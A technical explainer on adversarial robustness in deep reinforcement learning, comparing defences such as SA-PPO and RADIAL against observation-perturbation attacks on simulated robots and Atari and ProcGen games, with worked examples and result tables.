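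D_KL = ½ Σᵢ ( (μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ )²

Training maximises PPO's clipped objective L(θ) minus a weighted average of the worst divergence at each recorded observation:

L(θ) − κ · (1/N) Σ_s max over ŝ in B(s) of D_KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) )

N is the number of observations in the batch, and κ sets the weight of the penalty for changing the action. Zhang and colleagues chose κ for each robot from six values between 0.003 and 1.

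In the small network worked through earlier, with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the mean action at the true observation is −0.1, and the attacker can move it anywhere between −0.5 and 0.3. The largest shift is 0.4, so the worst KL divergence is ½ × (0.4/0.5)² = 0.32. IBP bounds the mean action between −0.7 and 0.5, which gives a largest shift of 0.6 and a divergence of ½ × (0.6/0.5)² = 0.72. The IBP bounds are 1.5 times too wide, and because the penalty squares the shift, it is 2.25 times too large. Training can lower the penalty towards 0.32 by tightening the bounds, but can lower it further only by making the policy respond less to its input.

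The penalty differs from Theorem 5 in a few ways. The theorem needs the largest distance over all states, while the penalty averages over the states the robot visited in training, which is much easier to optimise. A policy may therefore be steady along its usual gait but erratic elsewhere, and an attacker who unbalances the robot may push it into those erratic states. The penalty also divides by σ, so the same shift in torque is penalised less when the policy is noisier. It does not depend on the consequences of a shift, so one that would topple the walker is penalised as much as an equally large one while the foot is in the air.

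### Two ways to find the worst observation

Each evaluation of the penalty requires maximising the divergence over the box B(s). Ordinary gradient ascent cannot move from the true observation, because the divergence there is 0, its lowest possible value, and so the gradient is also 0. In the small network, changing the inputs by δ₁ and δ₂ shifts the mean action by δ₁ − 3δ₂. The divergence is proportional to the square of that shift, so its gradient is 0 when δ₁ and δ₂ are both 0.

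Zhang and colleagues' simpler solution is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every step:

ŝₖ₊₁ = Π( ŝₖ + η∇D(ŝₖ) + √(2η/β) ξₖ )

D is the divergence to be maximised, η the step size, ξₖ a fresh draw of Gaussian noise and Π the projection back into the box. A larger β means less noise. The noise moves the search away from the minimum of D, where the gradient is zero, and the search can then follow the gradient to increase D. In the small network, it ends at one of two corners, (0.6, 0.1) or (0.4, 0.3), both of which shift the mean action by the full 0.4. Ten steps per observation were enough in the robot experiments.

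The alternative is convex relaxation, the family of methods that includes CROWN. It replaces the maximum with a proven upper bound. If training brings that bound down to 0.1, no observation in the box can cause a divergence above 0.1. SGLD, like PGD, finds an actual observation but does not prove an upper bound on the divergence.

SA-DDPG and SA-DQN extend the penalty to algorithms with deterministic policies. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) returns one exact action per observation, and any two different actions have a total variation distance of 1, however close they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine Gaussian noise of spread σ around each action. For two actions a small distance d apart, the total variation distance is then about 0.4d/σ, so SA-DDPG penalises the largest d within the box. (Their Theorem 6 gives 0.8d/σ because its proof omits a factor of ½, but adjusting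 the penalty's weight compensates for this.) For a deep Q-network, the total variation distance is 0 if the preferred action stays the same and 1 if it changes. SA-DQN penalises the largest amount by which any other action's Q-value can exceed the preferred action's within the box. The penalty stops falling once the preferred action leads by a small margin throughout the box.

### Stronger attacks for testing

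The existing attacks on PPO were weak, so a defence could look good against them without being robust. The critic attack described earlier searches for an action with a low Q-value, which requires a Q-function, and PPO learns only V. The usual substitute searches for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). But V(ŝ) estimates the return the robot would get if it were really in state ŝ, and the robot is still in its true state. If the policy is shown an observation of a robot about to fall, it may well choose a torque that is harmless to a robot walking normally. Against the ordinary PPO walker, this attack lowered the average return only from 4,620 to 4,589, a smaller drop than random noise caused.

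The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no value function. It uses SGLD to find the observation in the box that maximises D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ)), the same quantity that SA-PPO penalises. A good score under MAD therefore suggests that training achieved its objective, but is weaker evidence of general robustness. A large change in the action is also not always harmful. MAD cut the ordinary Humanoid policy's score from 5,271 to 1,140, but the ordinary Walker policy still scored 4,469 under the attack.

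The robust Sarsa (RS) attack looks for harmful changes. The attacker first runs the finished policy and records each state, action, reward, next state and next action. Sarsa, an old reinforcement learning method, then fits a Q-function to the record, with an extra term for robustness:

Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

The first sum is small when each Q-value agrees with the reward that followed plus the discounted Q-value of the next step. The second penalises a Q-function that changes sharply when the action changes slightly. Without this penalty, the learned Q-function can wrongly give harmless actions very low values, and the attack would steer the policy towards them. Zhang and colleagues bound the inner maximum by convex relaxation, so the attack uses the same technique as the defence. Once Q is trained, the attacker uses gradient descent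 at each step to search for the ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), where s is the true state.

Adding the robustness term usually made the attack far stronger. It lowered the ordinary walker's average return under attack from 2,225 to 914, and the convex SA-PPO walker's from 3,701 to 2,168. The ordinary Humanoid policy was an exception, as its return rose from 716 to 1,036.

A fifth attack combines RS and MAD in one weighted loss. The team tried several weights and kept the lowest return. All these attacks choose each false observation separately. RS accounts for later rewards through its Q-function, but that function is learned from runs without an attacker, so it estimates returns as if the interference stopped after the current step. RS can therefore miss harm that an attacker could cause by interfering over several steps.

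### Results on three robots

The main experiments used Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper with 11 observed numbers, and Humanoid with 376. The budget was again 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.075 for the other two. SA-PPO kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for ordinary PPO and added only κ. As baselines, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO normally and with the critic attack on half or all of the training steps. Each return below is one trained policy's average over 50 episodes, given first without an attack and then under whichever of five attacks (random noise, critic, MAD, RS and the combination) lowered it most.

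| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 / 733 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO, half of steps attacked | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| PPO, all steps attacked | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| SA-PPO with SGLD | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO with convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

*Average return, undisturbed / under the strongest of the five attacks*

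Naive adversarial training collapsed on all three robots, even though the critic attack has little effect on a fully trained walker. With DDPG, it did less harm to performance without an attack but still failed as a defence. Under the strongest attack, the ordinary DDPG Hopper policy earned 606, while one trained with attacks on half its steps earned 41.

SA-PPO raised the return under attack on every robot, but by very different amounts. With SGLD, Humanoid kept 92 per cent of its undisturbed return, compared with 17 per cent for ordinary PPO. The walker kept half and Hopper kept 40 per cent. The SGLD walker's return under the strongest attack also varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 1,200, so some episodes went nearly as well as usual while others ended badly.

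PPO's results vary a lot between training runs, so the team trained at least 15 policies with each method on each robot. The median and both quartiles of the return under attack were higher for SA-PPO, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference. The gain on the undisturbed Humanoid was also consistent across runs. Ordinary PPO had reached a return of only about 2,000 on Humanoid with the published settings, so the team searched for better learning rates until it reached about 5,000. SA-PPO did well with both the published and the tuned settings, perhaps because a policy that reacts less to small changes in 376 inputs is easier to train.

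The returns measured under attack are upper bounds on the worst-case return, and sometimes loose ones. The table lists 884 for the ordinary Humanoid policy, but a separate test of the Sarsa attack without the robustness term reduced its return to 716. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) later reported that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning lowered the return of SA-PPO policies further. They argued that smoothing the network does not by itself correct a policy whose plan leaves no room for error.

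### Why the version without a guarantee scored higher

SGLD doesn't give a proven bound, but policies trained with it scored higher under the strongest attack than those trained with convex relaxation on all three robots. One likely reason is that the convex bounds are loose. At the same κ, an overestimate like the small network's 0.72 makes the penalty heavier, which makes the policy less responsive to readings it needs. Consistent with this, the convex version scored lower on Walker2d and Humanoid even when undisturbed. Hopper doesn't fit this explanation, because the convex version scored higher there when undisturbed and lower under attack.

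The results for individual attacks are more informative. Under MAD, which looks for the largest change in action, both versions kept 97 per cent of their undisturbed return on the walker and over 99 per cent on Humanoid. On these two robots the SGLD version did better only under RS and the combined attack, which choose changes for the damage they do. Both versions had evidently made the action steady enough that the size of the changes alone was no longer the problem. They differed in how much harm the remaining small changes could do, which neither version trains against.

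SGLD's lead may also be partly an artefact of testing. A policy trained against a gradient search may become hard to attack by gradient search in particular, and MAD, RS and their combination all search by gradient. The 2020 results don't rule this out. The table also compares single policies, so the gap of only about 180 points between the two versions on Hopper under attack could easily be chance, though the gap on Humanoid is nearly 1,400.

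Other algorithms give no consistent ranking. Of the five robot tasks with SA-DDPG, SGLD was ahead under attack on Ant, Hopper and (barely) Reacher. Convex relaxation won clearly on Walker2d, 1,986 against 1,210, and on a balancing pendulum, where it kept the maximum score of 1,000 and SGLD fell to 423. On Atari games with a budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version of SA-DQN that finds the worst observation by PGD instead of SGLD:

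| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN with PGD | SA-DQN with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 45,534 / 0 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 |

*Average return, undisturbed / under a ten-step PGD attack*

The convex version lost essentially nothing in any game, and a 50-step attack did no further damage. The results probably differ from those for the robots because of the type of action. Atari actions are discrete, so if the preferred action provably keeps the highest value throughout the box, the attacker has no effect at that frame. A robot's torques are continuous and always shift a little under attack, so a bound on the shift limits the attacker's effect without eliminating it. The guarantee adds modestly to training time, which was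 about 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 40 for the version that searches by gradient and 15 for an ordinary Q-network.

For the robots, the convex version gives proven limits on how far the action can move. The certified KL divergence was 0.12 for Hopper, 0.10 for Walker2d and 3.5 for Humanoid. For ordinary PPO, even with the tighter CROWN bounds, it was about 32 for both Hopper and Walker2d and over 900,000 for Humanoid. For Gaussians with equal covariance, the convex version's limits convert exactly to total variation distances of at most 0.20 for Hopper, 0.18 for Walker2d and 0.82 for Humanoid. Walker2d's 0.18 is about 35 times the 0.005 below which Theorem 5 is informative. A larger κ would tighten the limits but reduce performance.

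The limits also do not match how well the robots withstood the attacks. Hopper has a tight certificate but kept only a third of its return, while Humanoid, whose certificate allows almost any change of behaviour, kept nearly three-quarters. Humanoid's bound may be loose, because the attacker can change 376 inputs at once. A loose bound cannot explain Hopper's losses, because its action provably stays close to the original.

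## RADIAL-PPO: training on a worst-case version of the PPO loss

Hopper's losses under SA-PPO suggest that limiting how far an attacker can move the action may not be enough. PPO uses the advantage to estimate which actions help and which hurt, but SA-PPO's penalty doesn't use that estimate. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) introduces RADIAL, short for "robust adversarial loss", which does use it.

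The training loss is a weighted average of two losses:

L_RADIAL = κ L_nom + (1 − κ) L_adv

L_nom is the ordinary loss, which for PPO is the clipped objective with its sign reversed, since training minimises a loss. L_adv is an adversarial loss computed from the network's output bounds. The weight κ lies between 0 and 1, and ordinary training corresponds to κ = 1. (SA-PPO also has a weight called κ, but there a larger value puts more weight on robustness, and here it puts less.)

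### The worst-case probability ratio

An attacker who changes the observation changes the new policy's probability for a recorded action, and therefore PPO's ratio ρ of new to old probability. RADIAL-PPO computes the loss with the least favourable probability that the output bounds allow anywhere in the box, which is the lowest if the advantage is positive and the highest if it is negative.

L_adv is an upper bound on the PPO loss for each record, whatever observation an attacker substitutes within the budget. This holds because PPO's objective moves in only one direction as ρ changes, and the sign of the advantage Â determines which. For a positive Â, the clipped objective min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)Â) equals Â times the smaller of ρ and 1 + c. It never falls as ρ rises, so the lowest possible ρ gives the lowest objective and the highest loss. For a negative Â, the objective equals Â times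 the larger of ρ and 1 − c. It never rises as ρ rises, so the highest possible ρ gives the highest loss.

This calculation changes only the new policy's probability. The old policy's probability and the advantage stay fixed because both come from running the old policy without an attacker.

Under a robot's Gaussian policy, the action is least likely when the mean is as far from it as the bounds allow, and most likely when the mean is as close as possible. If the action lies within the bounds, the closest possible mean is the action itself.

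In the small network worked through earlier, with ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the mean action is −0.1, and IBP bounds it between −0.7 and 0.5. Suppose the recorded action is 0.2 and the old policy is the same as the current one, so ρ is 1 without an attack. The action is 0.3 from the true mean, or 0.6 standard deviations, and its density is proportional to exp(−0.6²/2) = exp(−0.18). If the action was good, the worst mean is −0.7, which is 1.8 standard deviations from the action, and the density falls to exp(−1.62). The ratio is then exp(−1.44), or about 0.24. If the action was bad, the worst mean is 0.2, the same as the action, and the ratio rises to exp(0.18), or about 1.20.

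| Recorded action | Advantage | Worst mean | Worst-case ratio | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1 | −0.7 | 0.24 | −1 | −0.24 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | +1 | −0.7 | 0.06 | −1 | −0.06 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 0.5 | 4.22 | 1 | 4.22 |

*Worst-case ratios in the small network, ε = 0.1, σ = 0.5*

The action 0.8 lies outside the interval and is unusual for this policy, which samples an action at least that far from its mean about 7 per cent of the time. If the action has a negative advantage, an attacker who moves the mean to 0.5 makes it over four times as likely, and PPO's clip does not limit the resulting penalty.

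The derivatives of the loss determine what the policy learns from each case. For a good action of 0.2, training can lower the adversarial loss by raising the bottom of the interval from −0.7, either by tightening the bounds or by moving the whole interval towards 0.2. For a bad action of 0.8, it can lower the top of the interval. But for a bad action of 0.2, which lies inside the interval, shifting either end slightly doesn't change the adversarial loss. The adversarial loss then trains the policy only to increase σ, and only the ordinary loss pushes the mean away from the action.

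Loose bounds also affect good and bad actions differently. The true range of the mean is −0.5 to 0.3. With exact bounds, the worst-case ratio for an action of 0.2 would be 0.45 instead of 0.24 if the action is good, but would still be 1.20 if it is bad.

The walker has six torques, and its ratio is a product of six such factors. If every torque had the numbers in the first row of the table, the ratio would be about 0.0002. The loss would be almost flat there, so its gradient would be very small. Six torques like the one in the last row would multiply a bad action's probability by more than 5,000. RADIAL-PPO's slow increase of ε from a tiny value probably helps avoid both extremes, since narrow intervals keep the ratio near 1.

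For discrete actions, the network gives each action a score and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An action's lowest possible probability is computed from the lower bound on its own score and the upper bounds on all the others. Suppose two actions have scores of 1.0 and 0.7, with bounds of [0.6, 1.4] and [0.5, 0.9]. The first action's probability is 0.57 without an attack, and the bounds keep it between 0.43 and 0.71.

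### Weighing a deviation by its consequences

SA-PPO would add the same penalty in all four rows of the table above, because the worst KL divergence under the IBP bounds is 0.72 whichever action the robot took and however it turned out. In the same rows, RADIAL's adversarial loss exceeds the ordinary loss by 0.76, 0.20, 0.94 and 3.22. With advantages of ±0.1 instead of ±1, each excess would be a tenth as large. The same shift in the policy's action distribution therefore adds little to the loss when the walker's next torque hardly matters and the advantages are close to zero, but far more when some torques are much better than others.

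A single recorded advantage is a crude guide, however, because it measures how good the robot's action was, while an attacker would cause a different one, which may be just as good. The average over many records is more informative. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) shows that without the clip, the RADIAL loss equals minus the average advantage of the actions the attacked policy would choose in the recorded states. This holds because the ratio reweights the recorded actions, so that an action half as likely under attack counts half as much.

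This identity holds only if the attacker's choice of observation fixes one distribution over actions. A real attacker meets this condition because it has to choose the observation before the policy draws its action. RADIAL is more pessimistic because it uses the worst observation for each recorded action separately. In the small network, suppose every action above −0.1 is good and every action below it is bad. RADIAL's worst-case probabilities are then 0.12 for the good actions and 0.98 for the bad ones, a total of about 1.09. No attacker could achieve both, because the probabilities under any one observation sum to 1, so even with exact output bounds the adversarial loss would somewhat overstate the danger.

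The 2021 paper does not prove that a low adversarial loss protects the return. Andam and colleagues supply a bound that connects them. Let J(π) be the expected return of an episode and π̃ the policy as it behaves under its worst attacker. Then

J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ −(1/(1 − γ)) E[ A(s, a) ] + α_A E[ D_TV( π(·|s), π̃(·|s) ) ]

α_A = 2γ max |A| / (1 − γ)²

Both averages are taken over states from episodes without an attack, and the actions in the first average come from π̃. The first term is RADIAL's loss up to a constant factor, and the second is the distance that SA-PPO penalises through the KL divergence.

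The first term would equal the lost return if it were averaged over the states that the attacked policy visits. Training doesn't record those states, because it runs the policy without an attacker. An attacked walker soon reaches positions that are rare in its normal gait, where the recorded advantages are a poor guide to what will happen next. RADIAL's loss does not account for this drift. SA-PPO's penalty limits it by keeping the attacked policy's actions close to the original ones, which also keeps its states closer.

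The new bound is no more useful as a certificate than Theorem 5 of the SA-PPO paper. With γ = 0.99, α_A is 19,800 times the largest advantage, so any realistic distance makes the right-hand side larger than the whole return. The bound does give a reason to use both objectives together. In Andam and colleagues' experiments, adding SA-PPO's penalty to RADIAL raised the return under the strongest attack on all three robots. On Walker2d, the combination reached 3,977, compared with 401 for SA-PPO's penalty alone and 543 for RADIAL alone. RADIAL alone scored far lower against these learned attackers than it had in the 2021 tests. On Hopper, adding the penalty raised RADIAL's return only from 859 to 1,054, and SA-PPO's penalty alone scored slightly higher, at 1,129.

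### Keeping the values of discrete actions apart

If a policy chooses from a short list of actions, an attacker can change its choice only by making another action's score overtake that of the preferred one. Oikarinen and colleagues use this to build a different adversarial loss for deep Q-networks. It penalises overlap between the intervals that contain the actions' Q-values. For a recorded action a and any other action y, let D(y) be the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, y), or 0 if it does not. Then

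L_adv = E[ Σ_y D(y) · max( 0, Q_high(s, y) − Q_low(s, a) + ½D(y) ) ]

where Q_low and Q_high are the output bounds. The second factor measures the overlap, plus a safety margin of half the difference in value. The first factor, D(y), makes the overlap count for more when the mistake would be more costly.

Suppose the two actions scored above have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.7, with the same bounds. Then D is 0.3 and the margin is 0.15. The intervals overlap by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the penalty is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.15) = 0.135. With Q-values of 1.00 and 0.99 and the same overlap, the penalty would be only about 0.003, because an attacker who swaps two nearly equal actions does almost no harm. Training treats D as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by giving good and bad actions equal Q-values.

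RADIAL-A3C works in nearly the same way. A3C is an older algorithm, related to PPO, in which several copies of the agent collect experience in parallel. Its policy network has no Q-values, so the loss measures the overlap between the scores that go into the softmax and weights that overlap by the difference between the actions' probabilities.

SA-DQN's penalty uses a fixed margin instead, which Oikarinen and colleagues give as 1. In Atari games, the Q-values of different actions often differ by less than that, because training clips each reward to between −1 and 1 and the agent picks a new action every four frames, so it can often correct a poor choice immediately. If the true Q-values are 1.0 and 0.7, the penalty pushes the network to widen the gap from 0.3 to 1, even when ε is 0. The network can do this only by outputting wrong values, such as 1.7 instead of 1.0. The error can then spread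 to earlier states, since a Q-network learns from the highest Q-value at the next step.

RADIAL's margin shrinks as the difference in value shrinks, and its penalty is 0 when ε is 0, so it does not force the values apart in this way. On an episode of Freeway, SA-DQN's Q-values were consistently higher than the discounted reward that followed, and they were more biased than RADIAL-DQN's. This bias does not necessarily harm the policy, which depends only on the order of the values. On RoadRunner without perturbations, SA-DQN had the highest score of all the agents compared.

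Setting RADIAL's margin to half the difference matters a good deal. On RoadRunner, the undisturbed score was 44,495 with that margin, but 20,385 with a quarter of the difference and 4,870 with three-quarters. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the last result to a requirement so strict that the policy collapses into a simple one. That agent also scored exactly 4,870 at every attack strength, which is consistent with a policy that no longer responds to the screen. Agents trained without any margin did not become robust enough.

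The overlap loss does not extend to robots, because torques are continuous. The sum over the other actions would become an integral over all possible torques, including values arbitrarily close to the recorded one. The intervals for these nearby torques must overlap with the interval for the recorded torque, and there is no reason to penalise that. A robot's policy network also outputs only a mean for each torque, so it has no separate score for every action to bound. RADIAL-PPO therefore uses the bound on the PPO loss, even for games with discrete actions.

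That kind of loss did worse for Q-networks. It bounds the squared error of the Q-values, so it penalises any change in them, even one that leaves the order of the actions the same. On RoadRunner, the score of a Q-network trained this way fell from 40,815 to 4,240 under an attack of 1/255, while a network trained with the overlap loss lost nothing at the same budget. For A3C on the same game, the two losses gave similar scores under attack, 30,930 and 31,960. A3C's loss, like PPO's, contains the probability of the action itself, so a bound on it is a better guide to what the agent will do. On BankHeist, though, A3C scored 975 under attack with the overlap loss and about 705 with the bounded loss.

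### Training time and the choice of bounds

Oikarinen and colleagues set κ to 0.5 for all their PPO agents, which gives the ordinary and adversarial losses equal weight. They did not try other values for the ProcGen games described below. For the Q-networks, they chose κ = 0.8 based on performance on Pong.

RADIAL-PPO took about two-thirds as long as SA-PPO to train on the robots. Later timings suggest that this was because it used IBP instead of CROWN-IBP, not because of its loss. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, rewrote both methods in one software library and trained each for two million steps on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. RADIAL took 2.4 hours and SA-PPO 2.2, compared with 1.2 for ordinary PPO. Computing the bounds took about 0.7 hours in RADIAL and 0.6 in SA-PPO.

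The earlier comparison on BankHeist and RoadRunner showed no need for tighter bounds in RADIAL's Q-networks, and on Pong, IBP and CROWN-IBP gave equal scores. On Freeway, CROWN-IBP scored higher than IBP without an attack (34.0 versus 33.2) but lower under an attack of 5/255 (25.8 versus 29.1).

The paper gives two different scores for the same IBP agent on BankHeist at 5/255. The comparison of bounds lists 1,348, but the main results list 1,182.5 and give 1,348 as the score at 3/255. If the main results are right, CROWN-IBP scored higher than IBP at 5/255, with 1,328.5. Oikarinen and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of bound for PPO, so it is unknown whether tighter bounds would improve RADIAL-PPO on a robot. The worked example gives some reason to expect that they would, since IBP nearly halved the worst-case ratio of a good action.

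### Rewards under attack

The robot tests used Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Each agent trained for about four million steps, with a perturbation budget of 0.075 for Walker2d and Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah. For comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' code for SA-PPO with convex relaxation. The attack was MAD, which searches for the perturbation that most changes the action distribution.

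| Training | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,635 / 1,283 / 670 | 2,741 / 1,524 / 970 | 5,566 / 5,179 / 1,484 |
| SA-PPO | 3,776 / 3,264 / 3,652 | 3,585 / 3,165 / 2,248 | 4,175 / 4,179 / 4,173 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 5,252 / 4,475 / 3,895 | 3,738 / 3,252 / 2,499 | 4,724 / 4,480 / 4,009 |

*Average return over 50 episodes: undisturbed / MAD with ε = 0.075 / MAD with ε = 0.15*

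RADIAL-PPO scored highest on Walker2d and Hopper at every budget, but its lead varied. On Hopper at 0.075 it was 87 points, and each average has a standard error of more than 100, so the two methods are effectively tied. On Walker2d the lead was about 1,200 points, much larger than the variation between episodes, but at 0.15 it shrank to about 240, roughly one standard error of the difference.

Most of RADIAL's lead on Walker2d existed before the attack. Without an attack, RADIAL scored 5,252 and SA-PPO 3,776. At a budget of 0.075, RADIAL kept 85 per cent of its return and SA-PPO 86 per cent. On Hopper they kept 87 and 88 per cent respectively. RADIAL therefore resisted the attack about as well as SA-PPO in relative terms, while performing better without one. One would hope for this from a loss that penalises a deviation less when it matters little. But the table compares only one policy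 per method.

The ordinary walker shows how much that can matter. It earned 4,469 under MAD with a budget of 0.05 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but fell to about 1,970 at a smaller budget of 0.0375 in the RADIAL tests. The gap between these two policies, trained by the same algorithm, is larger than RADIAL's lead over SA-PPO.

On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO had the highest return without attacks and at budgets up to 0.075. It collapsed only at 0.15, where SA-PPO led with 4,173, against 4,009 for RADIAL. SA-PPO's return barely changed under any of the attacks, but this robustness came with a return without attacks that was a quarter lower than ordinary PPO's. One possible reason ordinary PPO withstood the smaller attacks is that a HalfCheetah episode does not end when the robot falls, so a single wrong torque is less likely to eliminate all later reward.

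The SA-PPO results showed that MAD can miss most of the damage. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a small compounding attack on the RADIAL robots. They trained a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, simulated three steps ahead with it, and chose the false observation that would push the simulated robot furthest from its normal course. At a budget of 0.075, this attack was about as strong as MAD. It reduced the walker's return to 4,350, compared with 4,475 under MAD, but was weaker than MAD on Hopper. They acknowledge as a weakness that the attack aims to divert the robot rather than make it fall. They did not use the robust Sarsa attack on the robots or train an attacker by reinforcement learning to lower the return.

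On the Atari games, RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN both held up well at the training budget of 1/255, and the methods separated under stronger attacks:

| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / 21 / −19.8 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 30 / 30.1 / 27.7 | 33.4 / 33.4 / 29.1 |
| BankHeist | 1,237 / 1,213 / 1,130 | 1,350 / 1,348 / 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | 44,300 / 20,170 / 3,350 | 44,445 / 39,560 / 23,820 |

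*Average score under a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 1/255 / 3/255 / 5/255*

At a perturbation size of 5/255 on Pong, SA-DQN lost almost every point and RADIAL-DQN won every one. But at 1/255, the output bounds proved that no attack could change SA-DQN's action on any frame, while they proved this for RADIAL-DQN on only 89 per cent of frames. RADIAL-DQN's lower figure is consistent with its loss, which tolerates overlap between actions of similar value. Fully training RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

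Ordinary A3C agents were already much harder to attack than ordinary Q-networks. On BankHeist, perturbations of size 1/255 lowered the A3C agent's score only from 1,109 to 1,103, but lowered the Q-network's from 1,326 to 30. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the A3C network contains pooling layers, which absorb many small changes to the image, and because A3C's training includes more random actions. The ordinary A3C agent was still vulnerable to larger perturbations. At 5/255, it scored 350 on RoadRunner, while RADIAL-A3C scored about 31,500.

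ProcGen is a set of video games whose levels are generated by a program, so an agent can face levels it has never seen. Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO and RADIAL-PPO on 200 levels of each of three games, with a budget of 1/255, and tested them on the full range of levels. They used a larger network than for Atari. RADIAL increased the training time from about four hours to eight.

| Game | PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
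|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 26.1 / 8.5 | 26.1 / 25.8 |
| Coinrun | 6.7 / 3.4 | 6.7 / 6.7 |
| Jumper | 4.2 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.6 |

*Average score over 1,000 episodes on unseen levels: undisturbed / PGD with ε = 5/255*

On Fruitbot and Coinrun, RADIAL lost almost no reward under an attack with five times the perturbation budget used in training. On Jumper the gain was small, partly because neither agent performed well on unseen levels even without an attack. Robust training also lowered scores on the training levels. On Jumper's training levels, ordinary PPO scored 8.7 and RADIAL scored 6.6.

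In these tests the agent always took its most probable action. When agents instead sampled actions from the policy, as they do in training, ordinary PPO's score on unseen Coinrun levels at 5/255 rose from 3.4 to 5.6, while RADIAL's barely changed, at 6.9. Part of ordinary PPO's weakness on Coinrun therefore came from how the test chose actions. On Coinrun's training levels, RADIAL scored slightly higher under the PGD attack at 5/255 (7.3) than without it (7.1). This can happen because the attack only pushes the agent away from its preferred action, and the alternative is sometimes better. Oikarinen and colleagues take such results as a sign that attacks on policies could be much improved. They also proposed a greedy worst-case reward for discrete actions, which estimates the score from the output bounds without running an attack.

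"Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss" avoids the common name "certified defense" because the method gives no certificate for observations it has not yet processed. The adversarial loss bounds the PPO loss at recorded observations, and anyone who wants a guarantee at a new observation must compute the bounds again there. The paper claims robustness only to norm-bounded perturbations, such as those in the box around an observation. It leaves changes in contrast or brightness to future work, and the method does not address changes in the environment itself. The paper also warns that a non-expert may find terms like "robustness" more reassuring than the methods justify.

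## Attackers who plan over the whole episode, and training against them

MAD picks the false observation that most changes the policy's action at the current step, ignoring later steps. In the small network worked through earlier, with ε = 0.1, the observations (0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3) tie for the largest change. The first raises the mean action by 0.4, and the second lowers it by 0.4. Suppose the action is a sideways push, the pushes add up, and the true readings stay near (0.5, 0.2). Over ten steps, an attacker who picks between the two observations at random shifts the robot by about 1 on average, because most of the pushes cancel out, while an attacker who always shows (0.4, 0.3) shifts it by 4.

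Both attackers cause the same action deviation at every step, so a penalty on that deviation treats them alike. A smaller deviation can do more harm than a larger one if it leads to a position from which the robot can't recover. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) use the term "myopic" for attacks that ignore the future. In their example, a myopic attacker only keeps the agent from its best move, while the strongest attacker leads it into a trap.

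### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

Since the attacker of a fixed policy faces an ordinary MDP, reinforcement learning can search for the best attack. When the attacker shows ŝ in state s, the next state follows

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

An observation outside B(s) earns a large negative reward, so the best attacker never shows one. The formula combines the policy and the environment into one system, which the attacker can sample without knowing how either part works. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used this setup to train an attacker with PPO. The attacker's network receives the true state and outputs a change to each coordinate, which the program clips to the box. The attacker has to run the policy many times but doesn't need its gradients. Sun and colleagues call this attack SA-RL.

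Zhang and colleagues also used a small grid world to show that the weakness doesn't come only from neural networks. They computed the agent's best route to a goal exactly, without a neural network, and let the attacker report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The best attacker repeatedly made the agent run into a trap.

The learned attacker, SA-RL, reduced returns more than the robust Sarsa (RS) attack did on two simulated robots. On Ant, a four-legged robot whose observations contain 111 numbers, RS cut ordinary PPO's return from 5,687 to 268, while SA-RL cut it to −872 by making the robot move backwards. On HalfCheetah, the return fell to 489 under RS and −660 under SA-RL.

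The best attacker reduces the policy's return to the lowest possible value, but reinforcement learning may not find that attacker, and its success depends on settings such as the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained between 100 and 200 attackers against each agent and reported the lowest resulting return.

### Choosing the action first, then the observation

SA-RL must choose a change for every coordinate of the observation. A walker's observation has 17 coordinates, but an Atari screen has one for every pixel. When Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL against ordinary Q-networks on Atari games, it did little harm. On Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, the agent still scored 20 out of 21.

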